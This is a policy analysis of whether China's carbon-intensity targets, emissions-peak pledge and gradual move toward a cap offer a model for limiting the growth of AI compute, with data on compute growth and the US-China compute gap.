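# Limiting the growth of AI compute on the model of China's carbon-intensity targets and emissions peak pledge

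## Background: emissions targets, AI compute and the gap between the United States and China

Some limits on carbon dioxide emissions fix a maximum total in tonnes, while others let the total keep rising for a time but restrain it through a ratio, a growth rate or a date. China long refused a fixed cap and instead pledged to emit less carbon dioxide per unit of GDP and to have its total emissions peak by about 2030. Governments could in principle set the same kinds of limits on AI compute, the computing power that companies and states use to build and run AI systems. AI compute has been growing far faster than emissions, and the United States has several times as much as China.

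### Intensity, GDP and total emissions

A country's carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of GDP, so total emissions follow from a multiplication:

emissions = carbon intensity × GDP

A carbon-intensity target limits emissions per dollar of GDP, so total emissions still depend on how much GDP grows. Suppose a country has a GDP of $100 billion and emits 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide per dollar, or 100 million tonnes a year. Over the next ten years, cleaner power plants and a shift from steel to services cut intensity by 40 percent, to 0.6 kilograms per dollar. If GDP doubles to $200 billion in that time, emissions rise by 20 percent, to 120 million tonnes. If GDP grows by only half, to $150 billion, emissions fall by 10 percent, to 90 million tonnes.

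The same arithmetic applies year by year. If GDP grows at a rate g and intensity falls at a rate d, emissions change by a factor of (1 + g)(1 − d). With GDP growth of 8 percent and a 4 percent fall in intensity, the factor is 1.08 × 0.96, or about 1.037, so emissions rise by about 3.7 percent. Emissions stay constant only when d equals g/(1 + g), so at 8 percent growth intensity must fall by about 7.4 percent every year.

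Four forms of limit come up again and again:

- An absolute cap limits a total, stated in tonnes or in computing operations.
- An intensity target limits a ratio, such as emissions per unit of GDP. The permitted total rises and falls with the denominator.
- A growth-rate cap limits how fast a total may rise each year from a stated starting level. With a starting level of 100 and a cap of 5 percent, the total may reach 105 after one year and about 128 after five.
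- A peak pledge is a promise that a total will stop rising by a stated date. Some pledges also state a maximum. Without one, the height of the peak is anyone's guess.

Intensity targets, growth-rate caps and deferred peaks are all relative limits, meaning that they let the limited quantity keep rising for a time. Whether a relative limit changes anything depends on business as usual, the path a country would expect to follow without a new target. For example, a target of cutting intensity by 40 percent has no effect if intensity was going to fall by 45 percent anyway.

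### What AI compute is, and why anyone would limit it

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers over a huge body of data, and the model's training compute is the number of operations this takes. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

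Installed compute is the total capacity of the AI chips that a country or company has in operation, measured in operations per second. It relates to training compute roughly as the size of a power station relates to the electricity it delivers in a month. Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, was the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) reports that it had 200,000 Nvidia chips and a theoretical peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If it ran at 40 percent of that peak (an assumption, though not an unusual one), a training run of Grok 4's size would take about 6.25 million seconds, or 72 days. The same machine could finish five such runs in a year, or train nothing and answer users' questions instead, so limiting either installed compute or training compute does not limit the other.

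AI chips differ a good deal in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* instead uses a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), based on Nvidia's H100. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and it performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A chip with twice that peak speed counts as two H100e. These speeds are specifications, and chips in use can run well below them.

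Compute is a candidate for limits because it drives capability and runs on hardware that inspectors can count. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, identifies scale as the dominant reason for AI progress, since developers who trained with more compute, power and data have consistently got better systems. Counting is easier because few companies make or own the chips. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold over 70 percent of the world's AI compute. Large data centers are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia,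 dates the opening of individual buildings from satellite images in which the cooling-tower fans appear to be turning.

Both reasons have weaknesses. Better algorithms let the same hardware achieve more, so effective compute (physical compute multiplied by that gain) grows faster than the stock of chips. Chips also go missing, as the Chinese figures below show.

### How fast compute is growing

AI compute is growing so fast that annual percentages are awkward, so researchers often state its growth in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. At 1 OOM a year, compute grows tenfold annually, and at 0.2 OOM a year it grows by a factor of about 1.58.

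Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. In September 2026, the largest training run in Epoch's data was still Grok 4, released in July 2025. At the fivefold rate, the record should have grown more than sixfold in those fourteen months. It is more likely that it did not because developers have not disclosed the compute of their newer models than because growth has stalled.

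AI supercomputers have grown more slowly than training runs. From a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues fitted a trend to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. Performance rose by a factor of 2.5 a year (90 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7). More chips per system and faster chips each contributed a factor of about 1.6. Company-owned systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and public ones by 1.9. Growth at the very top has since sped up. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder is Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100e.

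| Quantity | Period | Factor per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5 | 0.70 | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |
| Largest AI data center | since August 2024 | 3.3 | 0.52 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| World's installed AI compute | since 2022 | 3.3 | 0.52 | 7 months | Stanford HAI |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 9 months | Pilz and colleagues |
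| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 9 months | Epoch AI |

For comparison, an economy that grows at 5 percent a year doubles in about 14 years.

The compute used in training runs can grow faster than the total supply of chips, partly because developers let the runs last longer. Training time for frontier models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects this to end around 2027 (with an interval from 2025 to 2029), since runs of more than nine months or so stop making economic sense. The leading developers have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips, but that share can't grow indefinitely. Epoch AI points out that once a few laboratories use most of the available compute, their growth depends much more directly on total chip production.

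Growth in total production has slowed. Quarterly additions of computing capacity rose about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The installed stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge, but its growth will fall toward 2.5-fold if sales keep growing at that rate. The choice of growth rate greatly changes the business-as-usual path against which a limit is measured. Over five years, compute would grow about 100-fold at 2.5-fold a year, nearly 400-fold at 3.3-fold, and more than 3,000-fold at the fivefold annual rate of training compute.

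### The gap between the United States and China

China's share of the world's AI compute depends on whether one counts the chips inside its borders, the chips its companies own or the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the broadest recent estimate, using customs records and domestic production figures to track where the hardware ends up. By its count, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent, including domestically made chips, in China.

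Chinese companies lawfully owned just over 5 percent of the cumulative computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, and their share had been falling. This figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of compute were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The paper uses two methods. The first adds up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100e, and scales up the sum to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of gray-market dealers inside China by the volume each was likely to handle. The weak point is the detection rate, which the paper could only place somewhere between 10 and 80 percent.

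By the end of 2025, China had legally bought or domestically made chips equal to about 1.2 million H100e. Smuggled chips bring the total to around 1.9 million, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 million depending on how many were smuggled. The world's stock was 17.1 million H100e according to Stanford HAI's report and nearer 20 million according to Epoch. If the United States held 72 percent of it, the American stock was between 12 and 14 million H100e. That could be four to ten times China's stock, and seven times is still a fair central guess.

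Other evidence fits this range without narrowing it much. In March 2025, the United States had 75 percent of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset and China had 15 percent, a ratio of five to one, but the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's data on computing clusters in its own comparison and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is thin and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute unless sellers have to identify their customers.

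The totals for China also understate the compute available to Chinese companies, because none of them include the capacity these companies rent in foreign data centers, which US rules generally permit. But H100-equivalents overstate the performance of Huawei's Ascend chips, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and gets less work out of the same nominal speed.

The gap is wider for single sites, which matter for the largest training runs. Colossus 2 alone comes close to the central estimate for all of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. Huawei's Horinger campus has about 81,000 H100e, roughly 5 percent of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 104,000 in December 2026. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 at the start of the year.

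The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in October 2023, and in April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. The US government lifted the H20 restriction that July, and China then restricted H20 imports. By February 2026 the US government had loosened its controls on chips just below the frontier. To get a license, exporters must certify, among other things, that total shipments to China will not exceed 50 percent of equivalent shipments to American users, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). This condition limits a ratio, so the number of chips China may receive rises with the number American customers buy.

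Export controls widen the gap by keeping the newest chips and the best chipmaking machines out of China, while smuggling and licensed sales narrow it. Chinese factories cannot close it soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026 against Nvidia's 23 million. The main limit on Huawei's output is a shortage of fast memory. American licensing decisions may therefore change the gap more than Chinese production does in the next few years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so those sales would more than double China's stock of computing power at the end of 2025.

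In negotiations over a limit, the United States would be the leader, with more AI compute, and China the trailing power, trying to catch up. Under a growth-rate cap that applied equally to both, a seven-to-one ratio would stay the same for as long as both grew at the permitted rate. An absolute cap at the leader's present level would stop the leader's growth and leave the trailing power free to catch up. China's refusal to accept a fixed cap on emissions is some evidence that a country still catching up wants room to grow, but it does not show which limit on compute would give China that room.

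This raises two separate questions. The first is whether a trailing power would accept only relative limits. The second is whether such limits would reduce the risks from AI, since a country may accept a limit precisely because it permits everything the country already planned to do.

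## What China pledged on emissions, what it refused and why

China made its first emissions pledge in the autumn of 2009, as governments prepared for a UN climate conference in Copenhagen. They hoped to agree there on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty under which rich countries had accepted absolute caps on their emissions and developing countries had accepted none. By 2009 China was the world's largest emitter of carbon dioxide, but it still counted as a developing country, and it offered to reduce its carbon intensity, the ratio of emissions to GDP. Over the next seventeen years it tightened that target, set a date for its emissions to peak and eventually promised to cut its total emissions. As of October 2026, it had still not published a national cap in tonnes.

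### The pledges from 2009 to 2026

President Hu Jintao announced the form of the first target before its size. At a UN summit in New York on 22 September 2009, he promised that China would cut its carbon intensity significantly from the 2005 level by 2020, and he gave no percentage. Earlier Chinese targets had dealt with energy saving, low-carbon energy and forests rather than carbon dioxide itself, as Asuka, Li and Lu (2010) point out in *What constitutes meaningful participation from China?*

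Chinese researchers had been working on emissions per unit of GDP, or emissions intensity, for years. A national assessment report in February 2007 had proposed halving it between 2000 and 2020. Six days before Hu's speech, a task force at the Energy Research Institute published emissions scenarios. The institute belongs to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency. In the low-carbon scenario, intensity fell by 57 percent from 2005 to 2020, but total emissions kept rising until 2035.

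On 26 November, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of cutting carbon intensity by 40 to 45 percent from 2005 to 2020. A day earlier, the Obama administration had offered to bring American emissions 17 percent below their 2005 level by the same year. Unlike the American offer, China's target limited emissions only relative to GDP. Global Issues' *China's Carbon Commitment* reported at the time that Xie Zhenhua, the NDRC's deputy head, described the target as a domestic commitment, which China would write into its own development plans and verify by its own means, in effect declining outside verification. He called it voluntary but internationally binding, since "Chinese people stick to their word".

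The European Union had asked China for more, wanting its emissions 16 percent below business as usual by 2020. Asuka and colleagues translate this into an intensity cut of 53 percent, using the Energy Research Institute's scenarios. Those scenarios also imply that intensity would have fallen by about 45 percent under business as usual. In *Memo to Copenhagen*, however, Chandler and Wang (2009) flatly rejected the charge that the pledge required nothing new.

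China made its first promise about total emissions in November 2014, in a joint announcement with the United States in Beijing. Xi Jinping said China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and would try to reach the peak earlier, while Barack Obama pledged to cut American emissions to 26 to 28 percent below the 2005 level by 2025. China repeated the peak pledge in June 2015, in the national plan it submitted before the Paris climate conference, and added a pledge to cut carbon intensity by 60 to 65 percent from 2005 to 2030. China did not specify in either document how high its emissions would be at the peak.

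In September 2020, Xi told the UN General Assembly that emissions would peak "before" 2030 instead of "around" it, and that China would reach carbon neutrality before 2060. A carbon-neutral country removes as much carbon dioxide as it emits, so the neutrality pledge covered total emissions, though its deadline was forty years away. That December he raised the intensity target for 2030 to a cut of more than 65 percent. China formally submitted the revised pledges to the UN in 2021.

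The form of China's pledge changed again in 2025. Xi announced that the country would bring its greenhouse gas emissions 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035, "striving to do better", according to Liu's (2026) *Q&A* for the climate news site Carbon Brief. This pledge covers all greenhouse gases, whereas the earlier ones covered only carbon dioxide, which made up about four-fifths of China's total in 2021. It also has no intensity target, according to Patel's (2026) *Q&A* on the country's latest five-year plan.

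China's 2035 pledge limits total emissions to 7 to 10% below their peak, but the limit can't yet be converted into tonnes because China has not stated the level from which it will measure the cut. China emitted about 14 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2021, counted as carbon dioxide equivalent. If emissions peak at 14.5 billion tonnes, the pledge allows between 13.05 and 13.49 billion in 2035. If they peak at 15 billion, it allows between 13.5 and 13.95 billion. Each extra tonne at the peak adds at least 0.9 tonnes to what China may emit in 2035. The pledge will work as an absolute cap only once emissions have peaked and China has published the peak level.

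The government still uses a ratio for domestic targets. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, includes a binding target to cut carbon intensity by 17 percent.

| Announced | Quantity limited | Target | Average yearly fall in intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | CO₂ per unit of GDP | 40–45% below 2005 by 2020 | 3.3–3.9% |
| 2014–2015 | Total CO₂ | Peak around 2030 | – |
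| 2015 | CO₂ per unit of GDP | 60–65% below 2005 by 2030 | 3.6–4.1% |
| 2020 | Total CO₂ | Peak before 2030 | – |
| 2020 | CO₂ per unit of GDP | More than 65% below 2005 by 2030 | More than 4.1% |
| 2025 | Total greenhouse gases | 7–10% below peak by 2035 | – |
| 2026 | CO₂ per unit of GDP | 17% below 2025 by 2030 | 3.7% |

The yearly cut in carbon intensity that China pledges has barely changed since 2009. The headline percentages rose mostly because the period lengthened from fifteen years to twenty-five. Economic growth, however, has slowed. In 2009 the Energy Research Institute assumed that GDP would grow by 8.8 percent a year until 2020. At that rate, a target of cutting intensity by 3.9 percent a year still allows emissions to rise by about 4.6 percent a year. With GDP growth of 5 percent, a 3.7 percent annual cut allows emissions to rise by only 1.2 percent a year, and with growth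 of 3.8 percent it allows no rise at all. An intensity target therefore becomes close to a cap on emissions as growth slows, without being renegotiated.

The government calculated the 17 percent figure with a new method that includes emissions from industrial processes such as making cement and chemicals. The old method covered only energy. Lauri Myllyvirta, lead analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), told Patel that the new target leaves room for emissions to rise by 3 to 6 percent over the five years. Under the old method, China would have had to cut intensity by 23 percent to stay on course for its 2030 pledge, and its emissions would have had to fall by 2 percent. Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute calls the new target a "quiet recalibration" of a goal that had become difficult. China officially keeps its goal of more than 65 percent but has made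 it easier to meet.

### The reasons for refusing a cap

In public, Chinese officials mostly cited China's status as a developing country and the West's past emissions. The Kyoto Protocol exempted China from caps as a developing country, and in 2009 China wanted any successor to keep that exemption as a founding principle. Officials also argued that Western countries should act first because they had emitted most of the carbon dioxide accumulated in the atmosphere. They proposed that rich countries give 1 percent of their GDP to help poorer ones cut emissions. Hu's targets fitted this position because they belonged to a category that the UN talks had created for developing countries. Asuka and colleagues explain that China and other developing countries understood this category to mean voluntary action supported by money and technology from richer countries.

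Chandler and Wang report the government's argument that hundreds of millions of Chinese people were still poor and used little energy, and that the average American emitted four times as much carbon dioxide as the average Chinese person. Even if both countries met their 2020 targets, Americans would still emit twice as much per head.

This is a good argument against a low cap but a weaker one against a high cap, because a cap at, say, twice the 2005 level would also have left China plenty of room to develop. The most plausible further reason China preferred a ratio to a generous total is that nobody knew how fast the economy would grow.

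A fixed cap on emissions could have been very hard to meet or almost no constraint, depending on a growth rate that planners could not know in advance. The Energy Research Institute assumed that GDP would grow by 8.8 percent a year. At that rate, GDP would multiply by about 3.5 between 2005 and 2020, and a 45 percent cut in carbon intensity would leave emissions at 1.95 times their 2005 level. At 6 percent a year, GDP would multiply by 2.4, and the same cut would leave emissions at 1.3 times their 2005 level. If China had expected 6 percent growth and fixed the cap at 1.3 times, but the economy had grown by 8.8 percent a year, the country would have had to cut intensity by 63 percent or slow its growth. If it had fixed the cap at 1.95 times and the economy had grown by 6 percent a year, a 19 percent cut would have been enough.

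This explanation is an inference from the numbers. Officials are not on record as giving it in 2009, and it appears neither in the summary of Hu's speech by Asuka and colleagues nor in Xie's remarks as Global Issues reported them. Chandler and Wang also identified a weakness in it. An intensity target protects a country if growth is unexpectedly fast, but it becomes harder to meet when growth is slow. New factories are usually more efficient than old ones, so a fast-growing economy improves its average by building. In a slower one, the government has to close working plants to get the same result. Chandler and Wang therefore considered the 2009 target politically risky for China. Later events partly support their view. When China fell behind on its intensity target for 2021 to 2025, the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, blamed the pandemic, extreme weather and trade tensions.

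China's planning system gave it another reason to prefer a ratio, though this explanation, too, comes mainly from outside analysts. In its plan for 2006 to 2010, the central government had ordered a 20 percent cut in energy use per unit of GDP and left provinces and cities to carry it out. Chandler and Wang describe a policy with hundreds of efficiency standards, under which officials forced tens of thousands of factories, power plants and production lines to close. Many provinces fought to weaken the policy because they saw it as a drag on growth. So by 2009 Beijing already had a working, though unpopular, system for getting local governments to carry out an intensity target. Since coal, oil and gas produce most of China's carbon dioxide, a carbon target could use much of the same system.

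Chinese planners could handle totals as well as ratios. They later gave every province annual targets for both total energy consumption and energy intensity, according to China Policy (2024), a Beijing research firm. But they lacked good carbon accounts, and a government cannot fairly punish a province for exceeding an emissions total that it cannot measure. When the State Council drew up a plan for controlling total emissions in 2024, it set aside the period up to 2025 for building statistics, accounting standards and a national database of emission factors, which convert fuel use or production into tonnes of emissions.

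China once refused to make promises about its total emissions. It has since promised to cut them, but its officials still make the same argument about fairness. Global Times' *China to send delegation to COP31* reports that in October 2026, before that year's UN climate conference, Vice Environment Minister Li Gao invoked "common but differentiated responsibilities", the UN principle that countries' duties should reflect their different contributions and means. The principle commits China to the view that rich countries owe more and should pay more, which is compatible with several kinds of limit, not only limits on emissions relative to GDP.

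### From a ratio to a total

China plans to move from limiting carbon intensity to limiting total carbon emissions through a policy called "dual control of carbon", which covers both. It replaces a system that controlled energy use and energy intensity. A limit on energy gives a province reason to hold back all energy use, including wind and solar power, whereas a limit on carbon mainly restricts fossil fuels.

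Chinese leaders proposed the change at an economic policy conference in 2021, according to CREA's *China's new work plan for carbon emissions*, and a Communist Party commission under Xi endorsed it in July 2023. In the spring of 2024, China Policy expected the new system to bring hard caps for the country and every province, and the government therefore to have to specify both the year and the level of the national peak. After the State Council published its work plan that August, China Policy's *emissions-focussed dual control scheme coming in 15th 5-year plan* (2024) concluded instead that binding limits on total emissions would come only after the peak.

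According to China Daily's *Accelerating the Full Transition from Dual-Control of Energy Consumption*, an English guide to the work plan, carbon intensity is the main target from 2026 to 2030 and total emissions are secondary. During this period, the government makes the cut in carbon intensity binding in national planning, drops its binding target for energy intensity and starts comprehensive accounting of total emissions. After the peak, total emissions become the main target and carbon intensity the secondary one. At the start of each five-year period, the central government gives every province targets for both, which provinces may divide among cities and large companies. Until 2030, provinces draw up carbon budgets based on their intensity targets. From 2031, the plan requires mandatory control of their total emissions.

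Provincial governments have adopted the same order. The implementation plan (2024) of the provincial government of Shanxi, one of China's main coal regions, gives priority to intensity from 2026 and to total emissions after the peak. The Inner Mongolia regional government's pilot plan (2023) made management of intensity binding and management of the total "flexible".

The work plan leaves some doubt about when the national switch will happen, because it ties the change in national priorities to the emissions peak, while mandatory provincial control is set for 2031. A Carbon Brief analysis found that emissions had been flat or falling since March 2024, so the peak may already have passed. But a peak is only certain in hindsight, and the government has not declared one. Carbon Brief's glossary entry *'Dual control of carbon'* places the binding national cap after 2030.

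China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for full implementation of dual control, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Yet its only binding emissions target is the 17 percent cut in carbon intensity. The previous plan, for 2021 to 2025, had introduced the idea of a cap on carbon dioxide without giving a figure, so observers had hoped this one would include a number. The State Council's action plan for reaching the peak, issued in July 2026, leads with the same 17 percent target, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan for carbon peaking during 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026).

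Later that month, the environment ministry and 18 other national bodies published a five-year climate plan. According to Climate Cooperation China's *China issues National Response to Climate Change 15th FYP* (2026), the plan calls for control of both total emissions and intensity but sets no national cap on the total. Industries in the national carbon market must cut emissions per unit of output by about 3 percent, which is another intensity target. The plan does include one quantity in tonnes, a "reduction capacity" of 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for gases such as methane, but this is an amount to avoid and does not limit the emissions that remain. Liu adds that its baseline is unclear.

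Provinces face a stricter regime than the country as a whole. In April 2026, the party leadership and the State Council issued rules for judging provincial leaders on their climate performance. The General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and State Council's *Comprehensive Evaluation and Assessment Measures for Carbon Peaking and Carbon Neutrality* (2026) apply from 2026 onward. Officials assess each province every year on five control indicators:

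- total carbon emissions
- the reduction in carbon intensity
- total coal consumption
- total oil consumption
- the share of non-fossil energy

They also use nine supporting indicators, in areas such as industry, transport and buildings. A province that misses a single control indicator is rated "unqualified", according to the full Chinese text from Xinhua. Its leaders must then send Beijing a corrective plan within 30 working days, and the party considers the results when deciding on promotions. A province with a fast-growing economy therefore fails if it exceeds its limit on total emissions, even if it has become more efficient.

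The rules still leave a good deal of slack. Each province drafts its own plan, with five-year and annual targets for every indicator, and the NDRC reviews the draft against national goals while allowing for differences in industry and resources. The rules set no national total that the provincial figures must add up to. The NDRC may also make allowances for natural disasters and other emergencies. In a *Q&A* on the new rules, Patel (2026) reports that Li Shuo expects the strength of the system to depend on further political bargaining. In the same article, Qin Qi of CREA welcomes the pass-or-fail judgements because they stop officials from hiding a bad result inside a broad score. She also notes that the rules rely more on internal reporting, and less on publishing the results, than earlier inspections did. Outsiders may therefore struggle to learn the provincial totals, let alone whether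 provinces kept to them.

China's carbon market covers about 8.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than 65 percent of the national total. In October 2026, the environment ministry said it would fix the total number of allowances first for industries whose emissions are already fairly stable, as Choi Heon-gyu of the Korean news agency Newspim reported. Here too, the government is choosing to fix totals where it expects little growth.

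| Quantity | 2026–2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| National carbon intensity | Main target, binding 17% cut | Secondary after the peak |
| National total CO₂ | Secondary, no published cap | Main target after the peak |
| Provincial total CO₂ | Annual pass-or-fail indicator | Mandatory control from 2031 |
| Provincial coal and oil use | Annual pass-or-fail indicators | No separate rule announced |
| Industries in the carbon market | About 3% less CO₂ per unit of output | Fixed totals first where emissions are stable |

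### A lasting preference or a stage

The order of events suggests that relative targets were a stage on the way to limits on total emissions. China promised to cut emissions per unit of GDP while its total emissions were rising fast, added a peak date when it could foresee an end to the rise, and promised to cut the total once emissions had levelled off. The 2024 work plan turns that order into policy. China Daily (2026) reports that from 2031 the NDRC will also lead the drafting of a national emissions-control plan in the first year of each five-year period. The government would be unlikely to build the accounts, provincial targets and career penalties needed to enforce limits on total emissions if it had a settled objection to such limits.

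Chandler and Wang wrote in 2009 that economists and policy analysts in China already thought the government might accept a cap on emissions from 2025, and then cut emissions by at least 30 percent by 2050. The cap now looks likely to come at least six years later than that. The Energy Research Institute placed the peak in 2035 even in its low-carbon scenario, but emissions look likely to peak at least five years earlier.

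That delay is the best evidence that uncertain growth was not the only obstacle to a cap. By 2026 the economy was growing at around 5 percent a year and emissions were already flat, so the uncertainty should have mattered much less. Yet the government published another intensity target, which permits emissions to rise further. Myllyvirta estimates in Carbon Brief (2026) that the target for 2026 alone, a 3.8 percent cut in intensity, would let emissions grow by up to 0.5 to 1 percent that year. He thinks a national cap may still appear before 2030. For now, the government seems to want room for emissions to grow even when it does not expect to need it, perhaps because worries about energy security have strengthened the case for keeping coal plants.

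On balance, China is moving slowly from intensity targets to limits on its total emissions. It promised a future cut in the total once a peak was in sight, but it intends to adopt a national cap in tonnes only after emissions have peaked. This is a difficult model for limiting AI compute, because China began to accept limits on its total emissions when they had almost stopped growing, whereas the world's installed AI compute has been more than tripling every year.

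## Choosing the form of a limit: ratio, growth rate, peak date or fixed cap

China's use of a ratio while its emissions were growing fast does not by itself make a ratio the right form for limiting compute. Every form of limit leaves something unknown when governments agree to it. A fixed cap sets the total, but governments can't be sure how hard a country will have to work to stay below it. An intensity target can make that effort more predictable but leaves the total uncertain. Economists have worked out when this tradeoff is worth making for emissions, and much of their reasoning applies to compute.

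### The four forms as formulas

The table gives the total that each form permits t years after the start. X₀ is the total at the start, r is the permitted annual growth, Y is the denominator of a ratio (such as GDP) and k is the permitted ratio.

| Form | Total permitted in year t | Unknown at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute cap | C | The effort needed to stay below C |
| Intensity target | kₜ × Yₜ | The total, until statisticians publish Yₜ |
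| Growth-rate cap | X₀ × (1 + r)ᵗ | The effort needed to stay on the path |
| Peak pledge for year T | Any amount before T, then no more than the total reached in T | The height of the peak and every later total |

If the ratio must fall by a fraction d each year, its value in year t is kₜ = k₀(1 − d)ᵗ, where k₀ is the starting ratio. The agreement fixes this ratio for every year, leaving only the denominator undetermined.

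A growth-rate cap with a fixed baseline is equivalent to a series of rising absolute caps that negotiators can calculate in advance. If a country begins with 100 units of compute and may grow by 0.2 OOM a year, it may have 158 units after one year, 251 after two, 398 after three, 631 after four and 1,000 after five. A treaty could list those five numbers and never mention a growth rate. An intensity target can't be written as a fixed list, because the compute it allows depends on the future value of its denominator.

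This holds only if the parties know the starting level. China had between 1.5 and 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a tenfold rise over five years would permit anything from 15 to 28 million. An agreement could instead apply the growth rate to each previous year's actual total, but a country would then have a reason to use its whole allowance every year, whether it needed the compute or not. If the country in the example reached only 120 units in the first year, it would be allowed only 190 in the second instead of 251.

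A peak pledge with a stated maximum is an absolute cap, because the total may never exceed that maximum. Without a maximum, a late date can permit a very high peak.

Any of these forms can be strict or lax. Ellerman and Sue Wing (2003), in *Absolute vs. Intensity-Based Emission Caps*, point out that a series of intensity targets can cut emissions every year if the ratio of emissions to GDP falls faster than GDP grows. Intensity targets can also allow emissions to rise, which is why Climate Action Tracker's *REACTION* to China's latest five-year plan criticizes them. If governments knew future GDP, they could convert any cap into an intensity target that produced the same emissions. Emissions under the two forms differ only when GDP differs from the forecast.

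### How much China's 17 percent target permits

China's current target allows emissions in 2030 to reach at most 0.83 × (1 + g)⁵ times their 2025 level, where g is the annual growth rate of GDP. Emissions can rise by 1.0 percent over the five years if GDP grows by 4 percent a year, by 3.4 percent if it grows by 4.5 percent, and by 5.9 percent if it grows by 5 percent. If annual growth is below about 3.8 percent, emissions have to fall, and at 3 percent growth they have to fall by nearly 4 percent.

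Growth forecasts fall on both sides of the middle case. Enerdata's *China's 15th five-year plan aims to cut carbon intensity by 17%* assumes growth of 4 to 4.5 percent a year, while IDDRI's *China's Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* gives the official growth target as 4.5 to 5 percent, the lowest since China began its economic reforms. Patel notes that the plan calls GDP growth merely "anticipatory" and leaves the government to propose a growth target each year. China has therefore committed to a carbon-intensity ratio without fixing GDP, its denominator.

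In Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon target tests balance between GDP growth and climate action*, Teng Fei of Tsinghua University estimates that one percentage point of annual growth changes output by about 5 percent over five years, or 600 to 700 million tonnes of emissions. He calls this kind of uncertainty a major reason why the plan has no cap on total emissions. That supports the explanation suggested by the 2009 growth figures, although Teng is a researcher and does not speak for the government.

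An intensity target also depends on both emissions and GDP statistics, and officials can revise either. China's annual reports for 2021 to 2025 add up to a 12.4 percent fall in carbon intensity, but the figure in the new plan is 17.7 percent. Myllyvirta and Schäpe, in *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, calculate that emissions rose by 13 percent if the first figure is right and by only 6 percent if the second is. They argue that the newly added industrial emissions cannot explain the whole gap. A cap in tonnes would still depend on emissions statistics, but not on GDP.

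### When a ratio makes the effort more predictable

The effort needed to meet a limit is the gap between the business-as-usual total and the permitted total. Ellerman and Sue Wing used an economic model to compare this effort under a fixed cap and an intensity target for Germany in 2010. They set the two limits to have the same effect if GDP grew as expected, then varied the growth rate. The carbon price in the table is the cost of avoiding the last tonne, in 1995 dollars per tonne of carbon.

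| Outcome in 2010 | GDP growth of 0.7% a year | 2.4% (expected) | 3.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions under fixed cap (million tonnes of carbon) | 215 | 215 | 215 |
| Carbon price under fixed cap | 0 | 148 | 324 |
| Emissions under intensity target (million tonnes of carbon) | 171 | 215 | 255 |
| Carbon price under intensity target | 122 | 148 | 173 |

The fixed cap held emissions steady, while the carbon price ranged from zero to more than twice its expected level. Under the intensity target, both emissions and the price stayed within about a fifth of their expected levels. In the slow-growth case, the intensity target was much stricter than the cap.

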